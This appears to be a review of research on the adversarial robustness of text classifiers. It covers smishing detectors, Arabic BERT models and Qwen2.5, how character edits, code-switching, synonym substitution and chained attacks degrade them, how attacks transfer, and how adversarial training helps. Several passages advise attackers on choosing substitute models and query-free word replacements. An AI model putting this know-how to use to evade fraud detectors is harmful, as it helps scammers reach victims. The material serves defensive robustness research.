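*Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* (Chiuseni, Bahizire and colleagues, 2026) compares five detectors of smishing, or phishing by text message, trained on English and Swahili messages. Two are bag-of-words models with TF-IDF weights, one combines a convolutional network with a BiLSTM, and two are multilingual transformers, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa.

The attacks used three kinds of edit at three intensities. The first disguises characters with look-alikes, invisible characters or misspellings. The second adds or removes spaces and changes punctuation. The third, code-switching, replaces key phrases with translations into the other language.

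They measured the share of its original F1 score that each detector lost:

relative loss = (F1 before − F1 after) ÷ F1 before.

For example, edits that disguised characters at high intensity lowered mBERT's F1 score from 0.94 to 0.80, a relative loss of 15%. The table gives the losses at low, medium and high intensity.

| Detector | Disguised characters | Spaces and punctuation | Code-switching |
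|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 6 / 54 / 95% | 2 / 13 / 89% | 2 / 43 / 70% |
| XGBoost | 3 / 46 / 99% | 1 / 52 / 91% | 0 / 22 / 25% |
| CNN + BiLSTM | 2 / 3 / 49% | 1 / 17 / 72% | 2 / 10 / 27% |
| mBERT | 5 / 5 / 15% | 5 / 19 / 32% | 2 / 2 / 3% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 1 / 4 / 23% | 0 / 10 / 35% | 2 / 4 / 5% |

The five detectors perform similarly when attacks are low in intensity, but at high intensity, disguised characters make the two bag-of-words models almost useless, while the transformers keep most of their performance.

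The near-total failure of the bag-of-words models is probably also due to the rarity of malicious messages, which make up only 1.3% of the total. If an edit makes every suspicious word unrecognisable, no evidence of fraud remains, so the model predicts the much more common label, "harmless", and misses nearly all the smishing. In a sentiment task with two equally common labels, the same edit would still leave accuracy near 50%.

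The attacks also differed. The transformers faced edits to the 3, 6 or 10 tokens with the highest attention weights, which the researchers took as a sign of importance, while the other detectors faced untargeted edits. This difference doesn't explain the result, because untargeted edits reduced the transformers' F1 scores by less than 3% at every intensity in preliminary tests. The gap would have been even wider if all five detectors had faced untargeted edits.

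Chiuseni and colleagues report strong statistical evidence for the gap (p = 0.0024), but the size of the gap is more persuasive than their test, which treats 15 combinations of detector and edit as independent. If each detector counts as one observation, comparing three older models with two transformers can't produce a p-value below 0.1, because there are only ten ways to choose two models out of five.

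The comparison between the two transformers, XLM-RoBERTa and mBERT, is less certain. XLM-RoBERTa had a slightly higher F1 score on unedited messages but lost more at high intensity. At low and medium intensity, it lost less than mBERT to both disguised characters and changed spacing. Chiuseni and colleagues conclude that good performance on clean text doesn't predict robustness, but the test set contained only about 71 malicious messages. If neither model raised false alarms, the difference in F1 under high-intensity disguised characters (0.73 compared with 0.80) would come to about six messages.

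### Five BERT-type models for Arabic

Two classifiers with nearly the same architecture can react very differently to the same edit. In *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026) fine-tuned five BERT-type models to classify the sentiment of Arabic tweets. AraBERT, MARBERT and CAMeLBERT specialise in Arabic, while mBERT and XLM-T are multilingual.

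The table gives the accuracy after each of six kinds of edit. Three change characters by adding diacritics (vowel marks that writers usually omit), replacing letters with similar-looking ones, or imitating the spelling of a dialect. Two replace important words, either with words that AraBERT predicts for the gap or with other conjunctions. The last paraphrases the tweet.

| Edit | AraBERT | MARBERT | CAMeLBERT | mBERT | XLM-T |
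|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 99% | 95% | 87% | 94% |
| Diacritics | 2% | 94% | 15% | 45% | 65% |
| Similar letters | 0% | 86% | 17% | 48% | 73% |
| Dialect spelling | 91% | 97% | 64% | 65% | 80% |
| Words from AraBERT | 81% | 60% | 71% | 48% | 50% |
| Conjunctions | 36% | 97.5% | 73.5% | 83% | 55% |
| Paraphrase | 14% | 14% | 22% | 28% | 11% |

On text edited with diacritics, AraBERT's accuracy is 92 points below MARBERT's. That gap is larger than any between BERT and the older networks in Singh and colleagues' tests. The ranking also depends on the type of edit, as AraBERT loses the most accuracy to diacritics, similar letters and conjunctions, but the least to words from its own predictions.

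Some of these accuracies are far below the 50% that guessing would give. Edits made without feedback from the classifier should rarely push accuracy that low. Alajmi and colleagues created separate character and word edits for each model, so they may have tried several versions until one worked. But they used the same paraphrases for all five models, and accuracy still fell to between 11% and 28%. The paraphrases may have reversed the sentiment of many tweets, or most of the attacked tweets may have had the same label, so the paraphrase results are weak evidence about any of the models.

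### When BERT is the most sensitive

BERT isn't always less sensitive to attacks than older networks. Alshahrani, Alshahrani and colleagues (2024), in *Arabic Synonym BERT-based Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, found that fine-tuned BERT models were more sensitive to a synonym attack than WordCNN and WordLSTM. According to Alajmi and colleagues, accuracy on one dataset fell by about 27 points for AraBERT and almost 5 for each of the older networks.

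The attack took its substitute words from AraBERT, so one possible explanation is that models are especially sensitive to substitutes from similar models. These substitutes might exploit AraBERT's weaknesses.

Other results contradict this. In Alajmi and colleagues' experiment, AraBERT was the least sensitive of the five models to words proposed by AraBERT, losing 13 points while the others lost between 24 and 44. In Singh and colleagues' tests, BAE, which took its substitutes from BERT, succeeded less often against BERT than against either older network. A plausible reason is that a language model proposes words to which it assigns a high probability in the same context, so a classifier built on that model may respond almost identically to the original and the substitute.

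The competition results fit the original explanation better. BERT-Attack, which uses BERT's predictions, did better against BERT than against RoBERTa on four of five tasks. CLARE, which according to Singh and colleagues uses RoBERTa's predictions, removed most of RoBERTa's advantage. But on COVID-19 claims, the chain of greedy search and TextFooler also removed RoBERTa's advantage, with a success score of 0.97 against RoBERTa and 0.85 against BERT, even though it takes its words from an embedding rather than from RoBERTa's predictions.

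To settle whether a model's own suggestions are especially harmful to it, researchers would have to test substitutes from BERT and from RoBERTa on both classifiers, with the same search and checks. If they are, each classifier should do worse on substitutes from its own family.

### Tokenization

Chiuseni and colleagues credit subword tokenization for much of the transformers' resistance. It splits words into smaller pieces, some of which can stay recognisable when a word is disguised. The transformers in that study were weakest against changes to spaces and punctuation, which fits this explanation because an extra space inside a word also breaks up its subwords.

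Subwords may not be the main reason for BERT's advantage over older networks, though. If they were, the advantage should be largest for character edits and small for synonyms, which are correctly spelt words. But across the competition's five tasks, the success score is a median of 12 points higher against the BiLSTM than against BERT with TextFooler, which replaces words, and only 5 points higher with DeepWordBug, which edits characters. This comparison isn't conclusive, because Lewoniewski and colleagues don't describe how the BiLSTM splits words.

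Using subwords also can't explain the differences between the Arabic models, since they all do it. The choice of subwords may still matter, because a vocabulary that includes common letter sequences with diacritics would keep more of a word intact than one that has to break it into single characters.

The 2020 experiments by Mathai and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of tokenization. In all four matched comparisons, adding typos to word replacement raised the attack's success rate more against the word-based LSTM (by 16 to 24 points) than against the character-based one (by 5 to 18). But when the attack only replaced words, the character-based LSTM was more sensitive every time.

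Tokenization therefore affects how much typos add to a combined attack, but it doesn't determine which classifier is weaker overall.

### Pre-training, clean accuracy and size

Pre-training seems to help most when an edited text resembles something in the pre-training data. The clearest case is code-switching, which reduced the multilingual transformers' F1 scores by at most 5%. These models had seen many languages in pre-training, so "money" and its Swahili translation probably have similar representations. The random forest treats the two as unrelated words, and its F1 score fell by up to 70%.

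The Arabic results partly support this explanation. MARBERT and XLM-T, whose pre-training included tweets, lost the least to diacritics and similar letters. Alajmi and colleagues suggest that MARBERT benefited from the noisy, mixed-script text in its training data. But CAMeLBERT lost 31 points to dialect spellings even though its pre-training included dialectal Arabic. AraBERT, pre-trained mostly on standard Arabic, lost only 3. Pre-training on a kind of language evidently isn't enough to make a model robust to it, and none of these comparisons isolates the effect of pre-training data.

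Accuracy on unedited texts doesn't reliably predict robustness. AraBERT and XLM-T both start at 94% accuracy, but adding diacritics lowers AraBERT to 2% and XLM-T to 65%. In Singh and colleagues' tests, BERT was the most accurate classifier and usually the least sensitive, but this could be because pre-training improves both accuracy and robustness.

There is less evidence on model size. In experiments by Ryu and colleagues, the same combination of edits changed about twice as many labels for Llama-3.1-8B as for Qwen3-8B, although the two models have about the same number of parameters. Size alone can't explain that difference, but a proper test of size would compare small and large versions of one model with the same pre-training and fine-tuning.

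Yuan and colleagues offer another explanation for BERT's robustness. They found that BERT-type models spread their attention over more words, while other networks often relied on a few keywords, so an attacker has to change more words to mislead BERT. This could explain the results with synonyms, which subword tokenization can't. Chiuseni and colleagues similarly suggest that XLM-RoBERTa's losses at high intensity come from its attention being more concentrated than mBERT's. However, they didn't compare their targeted edits with edits to the same number of random tokens, and a word with a high attention weight doesn't necessarily affect the decision.

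### How the gain from combining varies with the victim

In the *OASIS* experiments, the chain's average gain over the best single attack on each dataset was 6.1 percentage points for WordCNN, 5.3 for WordLSTM, 3.0 for DistilBERT, 3.1 for Qwen2.5 without fine-tuning and 2.2 for Qwen2.5 with fine-tuning. The apparent decline from older to newer architectures depends on one dataset, SST-2. Without it, the averages are 2.9, 4.0, 3.7, 3.6 and 1.5, in the same order. For WordCNN alone, the gain ranges from 1.2 points on AG News to 15.8 on SST-2, so the dataset matters at least as much as the architecture.

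The best single attack also changes with the victim, and the two versions of Qwen2.5 show that the architecture isn't the only reason. Chen and colleagues obtained these success rates with the two attacks that lead on one version or the other:

| Attack and version | SST-2 | AG News | Yahoo | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LimeAttack, zero-shot | 47.2% | 53.6% | 49.4% | 38.3% |
| LimeAttack, fine-tuned | 22.9% | 15.7% | 22.1% | 16.2% |
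| HQAAttack, zero-shot | 18.5% | 19.3% | 18.7% | 16.1% |
| HQAAttack, fine-tuned | 37.5% | 40.4% | 55.8% | 61.3% |

Fine-tuning makes the model less than half as sensitive to LimeAttack but at least twice as sensitive to HQAAttack. Testing only one of these attacks would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about whether fine-tuning helps. Some of the single-attack figures for the fine-tuned version may come from different settings, but a looser or stricter limit would probably have moved the results of both attacks in the same direction.

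Therefore, even an attacker who knows the victim's architecture can't tell which single attack will work best. A chain of attacks helps most in this situation.

### Texts that fool more than one architecture

Yuan and colleagues studied 63 models to find which differences between a substitute model and the victim most hinder the transfer of adversarial examples.

For each victim model, the baseline was how often examples made on one copy of the model fooled another copy with different random starting values. One property of the substitute model was then changed at a time. The table shows the average fall from the baseline, in percentage points, for examples made with PWWS.

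| What differs | AG News | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenization | 28.6 | 28.5 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 14.5 |
| Word embedding | 8.5 | 11.4 |
| Number of layers | 6.6 | 4.5 |

A genetic attack produced the same order but much smaller drops, between 1 and 5 points. These figures measure how similar the models' weaknesses are, not how sensitive each model is, because two networks that share most of their weaknesses can both be fragile.

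Adversarial examples don't transfer equally well in both directions between LSTMs and BERT-type models. On AG News, examples made on LSTMs with PWWS fooled BERT-type models 19% of the time, while examples made on BERT-type models fooled LSTMs 36% of the time. BERT differs from the LSTMs in tokenization, pre-training and architecture, so this comparison doesn't show which of these makes it more resistant to transferred examples.

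An attacker should therefore choose substitutes that differ in how they split text before choosing ones that differ in size. Yuan and colleagues combined several substitutes by averaging their scores and found diminishing gains beyond six. They used one such ensemble to derive a list of word replacements that needs no queries to the victim. On AG News, the choice of victim made a larger difference than access to its scores. The replacements succeeded on 75% of texts against convolutional networks, 76% against LSTMs and 33% against BERT. PWWS achieved similar rates on convolutional networks and BERT with about 175 queries per text.

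### Training against several kinds of edit

Whether adversarial training would stop an attacker who can switch between edits depends on each model's worst result, not its average.

Alajmi and colleagues retrained their five Arabic models with edited tweets and tested each kind of edit again. Accuracy improved for every model and every edit. The gains were largest for paraphrases, at 33 to 48 points. AraBERT's accuracy still reached only 23% with diacritics and 21% with similar letters. Retraining lowered accuracy on unedited tweets by 1 to 2 points and took 25% to 40% longer than ordinary training.

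If an attacker tries the five kinds of edit other than paraphrasing in turn, stopping when the label changes, the model's accuracy can't be higher than its lowest accuracy under any one of them.

| Model | Highest possible accuracy, before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | 0% | 21% |
| MARBERT | 60% | 84% |
| CAMeLBERT | 15% | 30% |
| mBERT | 45% | 56% |
| XLM-T | 50% | 73% |

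The true accuracy could be lower, because different edits may mislead a model on different tweets. For the retrained MARBERT, the separate losses add up to about 28 points, so a chain of all five would leave its accuracy between roughly 71% and 84%. AraBERT gains 21 points by this measure but remains easy to attack, because an attacker can choose one of the character edits that still mislead it.

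These limits apply to a fallback chain but not to a stack. Alajmi and colleagues tested each kind of edit separately, so a retrained model might handle diacritics and new conjunctions but fail when a tweet contains both. The training formula recommended, but not tested, in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, has the same gap:

training loss = L(f(x), y) + Σ λᵢ L(f(Aᵢ(x)), y).

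Here L measures the classifier's error on a text x with the correct label y, Aᵢ(x) is the text after attack i, and λᵢ is the weight of that attack. The sum includes each attack alone but no text changed by two attacks. With six attacks, covering every ordered pair would add 30 terms.

It is not yet clear whether those extra terms are necessary. A model that learns to ignore diacritics might ignore them whatever else has changed in the tweet, in which case training on single edits would be enough. Two findings give some reason to doubt this. In tests by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, training against character edits gave no protection against word replacement. In tests by Teja and colleagues, a ModernBERT detector had trained on edited texts, but mixes of word edits and of sentence edits still harmed it slightly more than the strongest single edit did.

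A direct test would train four copies of a classifier: one on misspellings, one on synonyms, one on both in separate texts, and one on both in the same text. It would then attack each copy with misspellings alone, synonyms alone, and both combined. If the copy trained on the two edits in separate texts resisted the combined attack as well as the one trained on them in the same text, defenders could add new kinds of edit to their training data one at a time.
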